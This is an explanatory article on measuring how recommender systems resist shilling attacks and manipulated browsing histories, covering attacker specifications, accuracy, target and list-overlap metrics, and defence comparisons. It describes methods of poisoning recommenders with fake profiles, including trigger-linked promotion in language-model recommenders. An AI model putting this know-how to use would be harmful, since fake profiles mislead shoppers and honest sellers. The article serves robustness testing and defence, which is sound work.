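# Adversarial robustness testing of recommender systems: how shilling attacks and manipulated browsing histories are measured

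## How recommenders learn from behaviour and how attackers exploit it

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Shops, video sites, music services and news feeds all use them. Most learn what to recommend from records of what people have rated, clicked, watched, bought or written. On an open platform, anyone with an account can add to those records, so an attacker can change what other people see by faking behaviour.

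Adversarial robustness testing measures how large that change can get. The tester attacks a copy of the recommender (the victim model) within limits set in advance in the test plan, then compares the outcome with a clean run (the same training and evaluation without any attack). The best-studied attack adds fake users, with fake ratings or clicks, to the data the recommender learns from. Researchers call this shilling, profile injection or data poisoning; "fake-profile attack" is the plainest name.

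### Predicting one reader's taste from other readers

Collaborative filtering, the technique behind most recommenders, assumes that people who agreed about some items will probably agree about others. It needs no information about the items themselves. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) illustrates both the method and its weakness with a tiny book database. Readers score books from 0 (strong dislike) to 1, and the recommender must predict the score a reader named Alice would give Item6. The table shows Alice, four of the seven genuine readers and two of the five fake ones. The second column gives each reader's Pearson correlation with Alice, calculated over the books both have scored, which runs from −1 for opposite tastes to 1 for matching ones.

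| Reader | Correlation with Alice | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 | Item6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | n/a | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? |
| User3 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 |
| User4 | 0.87 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| User2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| User6 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attack1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 |
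| Attack4 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 |

Without the two fake rows, the reader most like Alice is User3, who gave Item6 a 0.0. A recommender that copies the nearest neighbour's rating predicts 0.0. One that averages the three nearest neighbours' ratings, weighted by correlation, predicts (0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) / (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.11. Both predictions are too low for the book to be recommended to Alice.

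With the fake rows in place, Attack1 becomes her nearest neighbour and the single-neighbour prediction jumps to 1.0. Using the three nearest neighbours, now Attack1, Attack4 and User3, gives a weighted average of about 0.67, so the larger neighbourhood offers little protection. Eve, the book's author and the attacker, never touched the software, but she needed to know the genuine readers' scores. Burke and colleagues call this a perfect-knowledge attack and consider it unrealistic. In most tests, attackers have less precise information.

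*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) tested a practical version of the method with several refinements. It starts from the user's own average rating and adds the weighted average of how far each neighbour's rating lies above or below that neighbour's own average, which corrects for some people rating more harshly than others. It uses 20 neighbours and scales down similarities based on few shared items. Item-based collaborative filtering compares the columns of the table instead of the rows, and recommends items whose ratings resemble those of items the user already likes. Burke and colleagues point out that this makes attacks harder, because a fake user adds a complete row but only one entry to each column.

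Explicit ratings are scores that users give on purpose, such as four stars out of five. Implicit ratings are preferences that the platform infers from clicks, viewing time or purchases. They do not clearly show dislikes, because a user may still have liked a page that got less attention than another. To manipulate implicit ratings, an attacker needs a program that moves through the site and behaves like a visitor, instead of entering scores directly.

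Newer models apply the same principle with different calculations. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and adjusts them until multiplying a user's list with an item's list reproduces the known ratings. The same multiplication then predicts the missing ratings. Fake ratings shift the target item's numbers, which shifts every user's predicted rating for that item.

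Graph models treat users and items as points and each click or rating as a line between a user and an item. The numbers that represent each point depend on its neighbours and their neighbours, so a fake user's lines can bring the target item closer to items that many people like.

A sequential model predicts a user's next action from the ordered sequence of their past actions. It computes its representation of the user from their recent history each time it makes recommendations, so a change in that history can immediately change the list without any change to the model.

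Some recommenders now use large language models too. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds. In the first, the language model itself produces the list from a history written as text or short codes. In the second, it only helps a conventional recommender, for instance by turning item descriptions into numbers. They name systems at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon as deployed examples.

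### The top-K list and its accuracy

Users usually see a top-K list, the K items that the recommender ranks highest for them, best first, and rarely see predicted ratings. Lam and Riedl examined 137,991 recommendation searches on the film site MovieLens and found that the median search ended within the first 40 items. An attack that lifts a film from 500th place to 300th therefore changes many predictions but has almost no effect on what people watch.

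The hit rate, HR@K, is one of two common measures of a recommendation list's accuracy. The tester usually hides one item that each genuine user chose, trains the recommender on the remaining data, and checks whether the hidden item appears in that user's top K recommendations. HR@K is the share of users for whom it does. For example, if the hidden items rank 1, 3 and 7 for three of five users and are missing from the other two users' top 10, HR@10 is 3/5, or 0.60.

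NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. With one hidden item per user, an item at rank r scores 1 / log₂(r + 1) and a missing item scores 0. The three hits above score 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and dividing their sum by five users gives an NDCG@10 of about 0.37. If the first user's item slips from rank 1 to rank 7, HR@10 stays at 0.60 but NDCG@10 falls to 0.23. When the tester hides several items per user, the sum for each list is divided by the highest possible sum. For example, two hidden items at ranks 1 and 3 score 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.92.

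Both figures measure how well the recommender serves genuine users, and neither measures the promotion of an attacker's item. Attack papers often also use the name HR@K for the share of genuine users whose list contains the attacker's item. A reader of a test report should check which meaning a table uses, since a successful promotion raises that share but may not change the HR@K that measures service to genuine users.

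### Where false behaviour gets in

In a fake-profile attack, the invented users rate or click the target item, which the attacker wants recommended more or less often, along with some ordinary items, called filler items, to look genuine. The attack has no effect until the platform retrains or updates the victim model on data that include the fakes. Even a neighbour method like the one in the book example, which has no separate training stage, must first include the new profiles in its similarity calculations. *CheatAgent* (2025) calls this poisoning, which takes place while the platform collects training data, and distinguishes it from evasion, which attacks a finished model in use.

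A polluted history is a real user's record of clicks, views or purchases in which someone else has inserted, swapped or deleted entries. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) places this attack in the test phase, after training. That holds for a sequential model, which reads the altered history at the user's next visit without retraining. A plain matrix-factorisation model stores a list of numbers for each user, so the edit has no effect until the next update. In *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) make a related point about collaborative filters that cannot handle new users or items until they are updated, and therefore survey only attacks on training.

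A recommender that reacts strongly to a few edits to users' histories may still face little danger from them if the platform guards those histories well. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), the known technique for tampering with histories relies on cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site in the visitor's name. The paper considers this hard to do at a large scale. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat a user's past behaviour as mostly beyond an attacker's control.

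Attackers can also alter the text that a recommender uses. Burke and colleagues compared false item descriptions with search-engine spam, in which page owners add misleading keywords so that their pages are found more often. Wang and colleagues describe subtler rewording of product text and consider recommenders built on language models especially vulnerable because they process that text. If a recommender uses descriptions when it makes recommendations, altered wording takes effect once the platform loads the new text, without retraining. If it learns from reviews during training, a fake review, like a fake rating, has no effect until the next training run.

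These differences largely determine how much computation a test needs. A fake-profile test requires at least two training runs, one on clean data and one on data containing the fake profiles, but a tester can try thousands of manipulated histories on one trained sequential model without retraining it.

### Specifying the attacker

A test result means little without a description of the attacker. Researchers began writing such descriptions in the field's first years. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) observed that researchers had compared collaborative filters on many measures but not on robustness, and sought to judge robustness against attacks by malicious users.

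Two years later Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments on about a million MovieLens ratings by 7,463 users, with 22 films as targets. In the most effective one, 100 fake users made the target films appear nineteen times more often in top-40 lists under user-based filtering. The reported percentages imply that the average list went from about 0.6 target films to roughly 11.5. Item-based filtering was far more resistant, and even the strongest attempt to promote the films left fewer than one per list. Mean absolute error, the usual accuracy check of the time, rose by at most 0.023 on the five-point scale in any experiment, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could have missed the attack.

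Lam and Riedl also listed the properties that distinguish attacks, including intent, targets, required knowledge and cost. Mobasher and colleagues formalised this work into a framework in 2007, and *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) still uses it. Current papers word the specification differently, but the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget cover it.

A push attack is meant to get a target item recommended more often, and a nuke attack less often. An untargeted attack is meant to worsen recommendations in general, which could serve a rival platform. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes untargeted attacks as rarer in practice, though researchers often use them to evaluate a model.

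Testers should also specify which items and users count towards the attack's goal. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* reserves nuke attacks for popular items and targets the best-rated film with at least 50 ratings. Demoting an item that nobody sees would be a pointless test. Burke and colleagues describe a seller who wants to promote a book and demote its competitors in the same genre, but only among readers of that genre. In *AlignPoison* (2026), a study of recommenders that generate their suggestions, the attacker ties the promotion of one item to a second item that serves as a trigger. Averaging results over all users could understate the effect of such an attack.

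A white-box attacker knows the victim model's structure and its parameters, the numbers it has learned. Cheng and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the algorithm but not the parameters, and "black-box" for one who knows neither. White-box access is uncommon in practice, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends it as a worst-case benchmark. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model may prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in recommender trained on whatever data are available.

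Labels such as "black-box" omit important details, especially what the attacker knows about the data. *IndirectAD* (2025) gives its black-box attacker a portion of the training data, because platforms such as Amazon and Steam have published parts of theirs. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the black-box attacker sees part of the interaction data and can also query the victim model a limited number of times. *AlignPoison* gives its black-box attacker the whole item catalogue and allows queries to the recommender with any history. The shared label does not make results against these three attackers comparable. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) handles this better by reporting the share of the training data visible to the attacker as a separate number.

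The **access** entry records what the attacker can change and see. Tests usually assume the attacker can open accounts. They should also state whether the attacker can edit histories or item text, and whether they can see the recommender's lists. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, the attacker sees the recommendation results but not the token probabilities (the language model's scores for each possible next piece of text), the model's parameters, or the platform's standing instructions to the model.

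The attack budget limits how much the attacker may do. For fake profiles, *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* defines it by the number of profiles and the number of items in each. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) sets fake users at 1% by default for every attack it compares.

A report of an attack's size needs both the number of fake users and the number of actions each one takes. Lam and Riedl's 100 fakes amounted to only 1.3% of the genuine users, but each fake rated all 3,404 films on the site, while a genuine user had rated 134 on average. Together the fakes contributed some 340,000 ratings, about a third as many as all the genuine users combined. Cheng and colleagues report that testers usually match the number of filler items per fake user to the data set's average per user.

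This invented example fills in the specification. A seller wants to promote a little-known kettle on a marketplace whose training data cover 50,000 genuine users, with an average of 20 actions each.

| Entry | The kettle seller |
|---|---|
| Goal | Push one target item, a kettle with fewer than ten purchases, into the top-10 lists of all genuine users |
| Knowledge | Black-box: no knowledge of the algorithm or its parameters; sees the public catalogue, average ratings and a published 10% sample of past interactions |
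| Access | Can open accounts, then click, buy and rate with them; sees the lists shown to those accounts; cannot edit other people's histories or any item text |
| Budget | 500 fake users (1% of the genuine number), at most 20 actions each, the target included; effect measured after one retraining |

Each line is written down so that readers can challenge it. Someone who thinks the sample is too generous can ask for a run without it. Another reader may object that no platform would let 500 new accounts through. *IndirectAD* addresses that objection by limiting its claim to what a small amount of poisoned data does once it is in the training set. It does not evaluate whether the accounts would get past every anti-abuse check first.

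### The trade in fake reviews

The kettle seller could get help. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for Amazon and Google reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook. Sellers offer free products or commissions in return for five-star reviews, and specialised websites coordinate individuals or bots to supply them. Honest sellers lose sales to competitors who buy reviews, and some feel tempted to do the same. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews and ratings, including whether the company has a business interest in letting fake reviews stay. It has made no finding against Amazon. Amazon has filed a series of lawsuits against brokers who create, sell or arrange fake reviews.

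Osborne studies reviews that mislead shoppers directly and does not measure their effect on recommenders. But a platform that trains on star ratings also trains on the bought ones. Fake implicit behaviour is sold too, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 New York Times investigation into sellers of fake YouTube views.

Prices give a rough check on whether a test's budget is realistic. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an undercover investigation, the British consumer organisation Which? found brokers asking as little as £4 a review. At that rate, 500 reviews cost £2,000. The kettle seller's 500 accounts would cost more, since each needs a believable history of clicks and purchases around its one useful rating. Lam and Riedl also counted obstacles such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups) as part of an attack's cost. Even at several times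 the price, an ordinary business could afford a budget of 1% fake users on a marketplace of this size.

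## Measuring what an attack changed

A test produces two recommendation lists for every genuine user, one from the clean run and one from the run under attack. Testers measure how much the attack reduced accuracy, how far it moved the target item, and how much the lists changed, whether or not they became less accurate. An attack can have a large effect on one of these and almost none on another. Testers leave the fake users' lists out of every average because nobody reads them.

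### Loss of accuracy

The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the usual formula. M is any accuracy measure in the clean run, and M′ is the same measure under attack:

relative change = |M′ − M| / M

If HR@10 falls from 0.60 to 0.54, the relative change is 10% and accuracy retention (M′ / M) is 90%. Several studies in the survey report only the absolute change, |M′ − M|, which is 0.06 here. That number means little without the clean value, because a loss of 0.06 is 10% of a clean HR@10 of 0.60 but 60% of a clean HR@10 of 0.10.

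A worse problem is that the vertical bars in the formula make a rise in accuracy look the same as a fall. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the attack from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* on a matrix-factorisation model trained on check-ins from the location-sharing service Gowalla. Recall@20, the share of hidden items that appear in users' top 20, fell from 11.35% to 10.72%, while NDCG@20 rose from 7.16% to 8.17%. The formula turns these into changes of 6% and 14%, so the improvement looks like the greater damage. A test report should omit the bars so that the sign shows whether accuracy rose or fell.

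Recommenders that predict ratings need an error measure instead, usually RMSE (root mean squared error). The tester squares the difference between each predicted and actual rating, averages the squares and takes the square root. One prediction that is two stars off counts as much as four that are one star off. An attack that does damage raises RMSE, whereas it lowers HR@K. Cheng and colleagues print a formula that divides the sum of squares by the number of users minus one, which approximates an average only if each user has a single test rating. With ten test ratings per user, it inflates RMSE about threefold. The relative change is unaffected, but the raw figures can't be compared with RMSE calculated the standard way.

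Accuracy loss is a suitable measure for untargeted attacks but, as in Lam and Riedl's experiments, a poor way to detect push attacks. Zhang and colleagues' survey includes an experiment with the sequential model SASRec on MIND, a data set of news reading. A push attack lowered NDCG@20 by 2.46%, while random misclicks, set at 10% to imitate ordinary human error, lowered it by 16.00%.

### Movement of the target item

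The oldest measure of promotion is prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating:

prediction shift = sum over users of (predicted rating under attack − predicted rating in the clean run) / number of users

In the book example, the three-neighbour prediction for Alice went from 0.11 to 0.67, a shift of +0.56. The shift is positive for a successful push attack and negative for a successful nuke attack. But a large shift may still leave the item too low in the list for users to see, and a small one may be enough to bring it into view where many items have nearly equal scores. If the fake ratings raise the predictions for all items equally, the shift is positive and no list changes. Many newer models also produce scores with no fixed scale, so a shift of 0.5 in one can't be compared with a shift of 0.5 in another.

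Target hit rate avoids these problems by counting lists. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues defines it, for one target item, as

target hit rate = eligible users whose top-K list contains the target / all eligible users

and averages the result over all targets. Eligible users are the genuine users who have not already interacted with the target. Suppose eight of the marketplace's 50,000 genuine users own the kettle from the earlier example. If the attack puts it into the top-10 lists of 2,500 of the remaining 49,992, its target hit rate is 5.0%.

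Target NDCG also accounts for the target's position in each list, scoring it the way ordinary NDCG scores a hidden item. If the kettle is first in all 2,500 lists, its target NDCG@10 is 0.050, but if it is tenth in all of them, the score falls to 0.014.

An average over several targets can hide a complete success. With five targets, an average hit rate of 20% could mean that each was recommended to a fifth of users, or that one was recommended to every user and the other four to none. The report should therefore list results for each target separately.

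Both measures need the clean value as well as the attacked one. According to the survey, many studies omit the clean value because they choose unpopular targets whose clean hit rate is close to zero. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where omitting it would make a failed attack look successful. On the film-rating data set FilmTrust, with randomly chosen targets, one simple push attack made the targets less visible, lowering their hit rate in top-50 lists from 16.17% to 10.05%.

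The choice of target also affects the result so much that a single headline figure would depend mostly on which kind of item the tester had picked. On MovieLens-1M, a data set of about a million film ratings, the same attack put randomly chosen targets into 24% of lists and targets with fewer than five ratings into 86%. Without the attack, both rates were zero.

A hit rate measured with an unrealistically large K can overstate how many users see the target item. In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) trained a recommender called AutoRec on Yelp business reviews and added about 3% fake users. All seven attacks reached a target hit rate of 100%, but K was 500, and the median MovieLens search ended within 40 items. A place in the top 500 may matter if a second model re-ranks those candidates, but it does not mean that anyone sees the item.

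A target item that stays outside the top K has a hit rate of zero, no matter how far it has climbed. Wang, Lian and colleagues therefore also plot rank shift, the change in the target's position for each user. Rank shift can reveal an attack that is close to succeeding and might succeed with a slightly larger budget.

### Changes in the lists themselves

Accuracy can stay the same while users get different recommendations. The survey by Zhang and colleagues illustrates this with two users, u and v, each with a top-3 list of numbered items.

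| User | Items the user would like | Clean top 3 | Top 3 under attack | Hits, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 to 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 1 → 2 |
| v | 5 to 12 | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 2 → 1 |

There are three hits in total both before and after the attack, so HR@3 does not change. If the lists are in ranking order, NDCG@3 does not reflect the attack's effect either, averaging 0.50 in both runs because user u gains exactly what user v loses.

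Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. It doesn't take into account whether anyone likes the items. User u's lists share items 8 and 10 out of 7, 8, 9 and 10, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. User v's lists share items 1 and 6 out of 1, 3, 5 and 6, which is also 0.5.

In this example, a tester could also have found the change by comparing hits user by user, but that comparison would miss an attack that replaced one unwanted item with another in the same list. Jaccard overlap would still fall. It ignores order, though, so a reversed list scores 1. The score is also lower than the share of items kept. Replacing one item in ten gives 9/11, or 0.82, and replacing five gives 0.33.

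Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. At each depth d, the tester works out what share of the first d items the two lists have in common. The weights p^(d−1) then make agreement near the top count most, with 0.9 as the usual value of p. The survey prints the formula with a cut-off at K:

RBO@K = (1 − p) × sum from d = 1 to K of p^(d−1) × (items shared in the first d places) / d

The maximum score in this version is below 1. Two identical lists agree completely at every depth, so each fraction equals 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − p) × (1 + p + … + p^(K−1)), which is 1 − p^K. With p = 0.9 and K = 10, the maximum is 1 − 0.349, or about 0.65, so a test with a pass mark of 0.8 would fail a recommender whose lists had not changed.

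*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022), the source of the formula, avoids this problem by summing the terms over the whole catalogue. Its smallest catalogue has 953 items, so the maximum score is practically 1. Testers who use only the top K can divide the result by 1 − p^K. With that correction, user u, whose first item changed, scores 0.37, and user v, whose first item stayed the same, scores 0.73. Jaccard overlap missed this difference.

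The formula Oh and colleagues use for RBO gives a much lower value for two randomly shuffled lists than the figure of about 0.5 they report. In a catalogue of 1,000 items, two such lists share on average a fraction d/1000 of their first d items, so with p = 0.9 the weighted sum is about 0.01. The figure of 0.5 would fit an unweighted average over all depths. A reader who relied on it would take an RBO of 0.4 for worse than chance, when it indicates substantial agreement near the top of the lists.

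Top-item agreement is the crudest of the list measures. The survey, which takes it from Shriver and colleagues, defines it as the share of users whose first item under attack was already in their clean list. It is easy to explain and covers the position users are most likely to notice, but it ignores every item below the first.

All these measures need a comparison with harmless changes, because recommendation lists are unstable. Oh and colleagues deleted one randomly chosen interaction from each training set, drawn from datasets of 134,489 to 1,293,103 interactions, then retrained four sequential models. They removed all randomness from training, so only the deletion could affect the results. Every user's list changed, but in the reported accuracy figures, mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 / rank for the hidden item) moved by at most 0.0009 and Recall@10 by at most 0.0032.

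A low overlap score after an attack is weak evidence that the attacker did damage. In the survey's experiments with SASRec, top-item agreement was 61% after the push attack and 25% after the random misclicks. A sensible control is to retrain the model on clean data with a different random seed, then again after random edits of the same size as the attack. Only change beyond what these controls produce can be attributed to the attacker.

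Averages can also hide which users' recommendations change most. Oh and colleagues built CASPER, a method that looks for the single interaction with the most knock-on effects on later ones. When they altered that interaction, the users who already had the least accurate recommendations also had the least stable lists. Reporting overlap separately for well-served and badly served users requires no further test runs, since the tester already has both lists for every user.

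### Two formulas for "robustness improvement"

Papers on defences often condense three hit rates into one score, called robustness improvement. The three are the target hit rate in the clean run, under attack without the defence, and under attack with it. Both surveys credit the score to Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, but they print different formulas. Cheng and colleagues have

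1 − (defended − clean) / (attacked − clean)

and Zhang and colleagues have

1 − (defended − clean) / (attacked − defended)

If the hit rate is 0.01 without an attack, 0.05 under attack, and 0.02 under attack with the defense, the first formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75 and the second gives 1 − 0.01/0.03 ≈ 0.67.

The first formula is almost certainly the original. Wang, Lian and colleagues also print it, citing the 2021 paper for the definition, and three of those four researchers also wrote the 2021 paper. The formula also has a plain meaning, the share of the attack's effect that the defence removed. It is 1 when the target returns to its clean hit rate and 0 when the defence removes none of the effect. The second formula gives 0 when the defence removes exactly half of the effect, and it divides by zero when the defence removes none.

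The gap between the two formulas is small for very good defences and very large for poor ones, as Wang, Lian and colleagues' FilmTrust results show. An optimised push attack on randomly chosen targets raised the target hit rate from 16.28% to 54.63%. Their own defence, which trains three models together and lets any two supply extra ratings to the third, reduced it to 40.86%. That scores 0.36 by the first formula and −0.79 by the second. Another defence, which adds random noise to the model's parameters during training, left the hit rate at 54.89%, slightly higher than with no defence. It scores −0.01 by the first formula and about 150 by the second, although 1 is meant to be a perfect score.

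Even the first formula becomes unreliable if the attack barely worked, because it then divides by a number close to zero. A report should print the three hit rates next to the score so readers can recalculate the score and see whether the attack had any effect to remove.

### Defences compared on news data

The survey's own comparison of defences reports a measure from each group. The experimenters sampled users from MIND, removed those with fewer than five interactions, and ran a bandwagon attack, in which the fake users' filler includes popular items. They tested the defences on two victim models, plain matrix factorisation (MF) and SASRec. The ± figures are the spreads reported in the survey.

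| Model and defence | NDCG@20, clean → attacked (%) | Relative change, sign ignored (%) | Target NDCG@20 | Top-item agreement, K = 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF, undefended | 0.69 → 0.67 | 2.90 ± 1.02 | 0.055 ± 0.005 | 70.59 ± 2.62 |
| MF + GraphRfi | 0.67 → 0.65 | 2.99 ± 1.25 | 0.050 ± 0.005 | 61.03 ± 1.90 |
| MF + LLM4Dec | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.32 ± 0.91 | 0.025 ± 0.003 | 65.10 ± 1.71 |
| MF + APR | 0.70 → 0.71 | 1.43 ± 1.62 | 0.026 ± 0.003 | 90.22 ± 2.91 |
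| MF + APT | 0.65 → 0.63 | 3.08 ± 2.96 | 0.046 ± 0.002 | 66.52 ± 5.07 |
| MF + PamaCF | 0.71 → 0.73 | 2.82 ± 0.27 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 96.31 ± 1.66 |
| SASRec, undefended | 6.50 → 6.34 | 2.46 ± 1.51 | 0.083 ± 0.001 | 60.59 ± 2.02 |
| SASRec + GraphRfi | 6.35 → 6.29 | 0.94 ± 1.35 | 0.067 ± 0.001 | 69.72 ± 3.50 |
| SASRec + LLM4Dec | 6.39 → 6.31 | 1.25 ± 0.90 | 0.060 ± 0.002 | 81.27 ± 4.63 |
| SASRec + LoRec | 6.52 → 6.72 | 3.07 ± 0.68 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 76.26 ± 3.91 |
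| SASRec + APR | 6.14 → 6.09 | 0.81 ± 1.68 | 0.088 ± 0.001 | 70.34 ± 2.10 |
| SASRec + ADVTrain | 6.33 → 6.36 | 0.47 ± 1.31 | 0.104 ± 0.001 | 71.01 ± 3.66 |

GraphRfi, LLM4Dec and LoRec look for fake users and reduce their influence. LLM4Dec and LoRec also use a large language model's general knowledge to do this. The others use adversarial training, which exposes the recommender to deliberately harmful changes while it learns. APR applies those changes to the recommender's parameters, and PamaCF does the same but adjusts their size for each user. APT, from *Fight Fire with Fire*, alters user profiles instead.

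The attacker did about a quarter better against SASRec when it was defended with ADVTrain, with the target measure rising from 0.083 to 0.104. Accuracy alone would suggest that the defense worked, because the relative change fell from 2.46% to 0.47%. But the two accuracy figures overlap once their spreads are included, so that improvement may be chance, while the two target figures are some twenty spreads apart.

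LoRec, by contrast, almost eliminated the promotion, reducing the target measure from 0.083 to 0.003, yet it has the largest relative change in accuracy of any SASRec row. The column omits the sign of the change, and LoRec's accuracy under attack rose, from 6.52% to 6.72%. PamaCF's 2.82% is also a rise. A reader who followed the survey's note that lower is better in this column would therefore underrate the strongest defence for each model.

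The list measure provides information that the other two don't. With matrix factorisation, LLM4Dec and APR held the target to almost the same level (0.025 and 0.026 respectively), but top-item agreement was 65% with LLM4Dec and 90% with APR. The survey explains that removing or adding users alters the training data, which disturbs everyone's recommendations, while changing parameters leaves the data unchanged. An operator who wants to keep recommendations stable would prefer APR here, though APR did nothing to stop the promotion in SASRec.

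The absolute size of the promotion is harder to judge because the survey gives no unit for the target column. Three of its matrix-factorisation figures, those for the undefended model, LLM4Dec and PamaCF, match the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, including the spreads. In that paper the figures are percentages, with a cut-off at 50 places instead of 20. If the survey's figures are also percentages, the attack barely promoted the target even in the undefended models. The experimenters also limited the training of the matrix-factorisation model, because with longer training the target scores became too low to compare. The table is therefore useful for ranking defences against this attack, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the attack would do to a fully trained recommender.

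The ranking also doesn't necessarily hold for other attacks. In the 2024 paper's Gowalla experiments, APR reduced the target hit rate of one attack from 0.201% to 0.034%. Against a simpler attack with random filler items, the rate was 0.148% without APR and 0.201% with it, although the spreads of the two figures overlap.

### Choosing measures for a test

A push attack can succeed completely and leave two of the three groups almost unchanged. Suppose an attacker gets the kettle into every eligible user's top-10 list. The kettle either enters at the top and moves everything else down one place, or replaces the tenth item.

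| Measure | Kettle enters in first place | Kettle enters in tenth place |
|---|---|---|
| Target hit rate | 100% | 100% |
| Target NDCG@10 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| RBO@10, p = 0.9, divided by its ceiling | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Top-item agreement | 0% | 100% |

Either way, HR@10 falls only for users whose hidden item was in tenth place. If that was 1% of users, HR@10 drops by one percentage point. In the second case, reporting only accuracy and rank-biased overlap would make the recommender look almost unchanged, although every one of those users now sees the attacker's product.

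Target measures have the reverse weakness, since they ignore what happens to the other items. When Xu, Wu and Lian defended a recommender called NSVD on the Yelp data, the target hit rate under one attack fell from 73% to 16%, but their accuracy measure also fell, from 0.405 to 0.390. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the platform, but an operator needs both figures to judge it. Some defences also slow the recommender. In the same study, the time to produce one user's list rose from 0.17 to 0.60 seconds.

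A defence can improve accuracy while also helping the attacker. In the 2024 paper's Gowalla experiments, an adversarial-training method called SharpCF raised Recall@20 under attack from 10.72% to 13.27%. The target hit rate also rose, from 0.201% to 0.303%, an increase well beyond the spreads of about 0.02 percentage points.

A report on a push or nuke attack needs at least the target hit rate, at a K that matches what users see, and the signed change in accuracy. It also needs a list measure if the operator wants to know about side effects on other items. An untargeted attack has no target item, so the report needs both accuracy and list overlap. The tester should choose the measures, K, p, the target items and any pass mark before the first run, because with this many measures available, almost any recommender will look robust on one of them.

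## Running a fake-profile test

Once the tester has specified the attacker and chosen the measures, a fake-profile test follows the same steps on any recommender. For the kettle seller, who has 500 fake users among 50,000 genuine ones, the tester would:

1. Split the genuine users' actions into a training part, a validation part for choosing settings, and a hidden test part.
2. Train the recommender on the training part alone, several times with different random seeds. These are the clean runs.
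3. Choose the target items, here the kettle and some other products of low, middling and high popularity.
4. Generate 500 fake users with at most 20 actions each, using only what the specification lets the seller know.
5. Add the fake users to the training part.
6. Retrain the recommender from scratch with the settings of the clean runs.
7. Produce top-10 lists for the genuine users only and compare them with the clean lists.
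8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for other seeds and targets.

### How each step can go wrong

Testers split the data into training and test sets before creating the fake profiles, because the attacker must not see the test set. Fake profiles modelled on users' choices in the test set would leak information about those choices into the training data, and that alone could raise the recommender's accuracy under attack.

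Researchers usually clean the data before splitting it, which can remove items an attacker would want to promote. For its Amazon book data, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* keeps only users and items with at least ten interactions. The same rule would remove the kettle because it has fewer than ten purchases. If the tester applied the rule after adding the fake users, the fake users' clicks would keep the kettle in the attacked data but it would be missing from the clean data, so the tester couldn't compare its results across the two runs.

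A fake-profile test needs a clean run, without the attack, to separate the attack's effect from the recommender's ordinary errors. Cheng and colleagues compared four recommenders under one attack on DVD ratings from the review site Ciao. LightGCN, a graph model, had an RMSE of 1.36, compared with 0.98 for NeuMF, a neural-network model related to matrix factorisation. They give a clean figure only for NeuMF (0.96), so LightGCN's larger error could come from the attack or from a poor fit to the data.

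A single clean run may not be enough either. *IndirectAD* reports two clean results for the same matrix-factorisation model on MovieLens-1M, with target hit rates of 5.36% and 5.82%. With the smallest attack, a single fake user, the rate was 6.20%, which is 0.38 percentage points above the second clean result. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two clean results, so it is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

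The targets should come from more than one popularity group, because the group that is easiest to promote differs between studies. In the experiments by Wang, Lian and colleagues, rarely rated films were much easier to promote than randomly chosen ones. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* found the opposite on a version of the same film data, with 1% fake users. Its attack raised the top-20 hit rate from 8.7% to 12.2% for popular targets, but only from 0.26% to 0.53% for unpopular ones.

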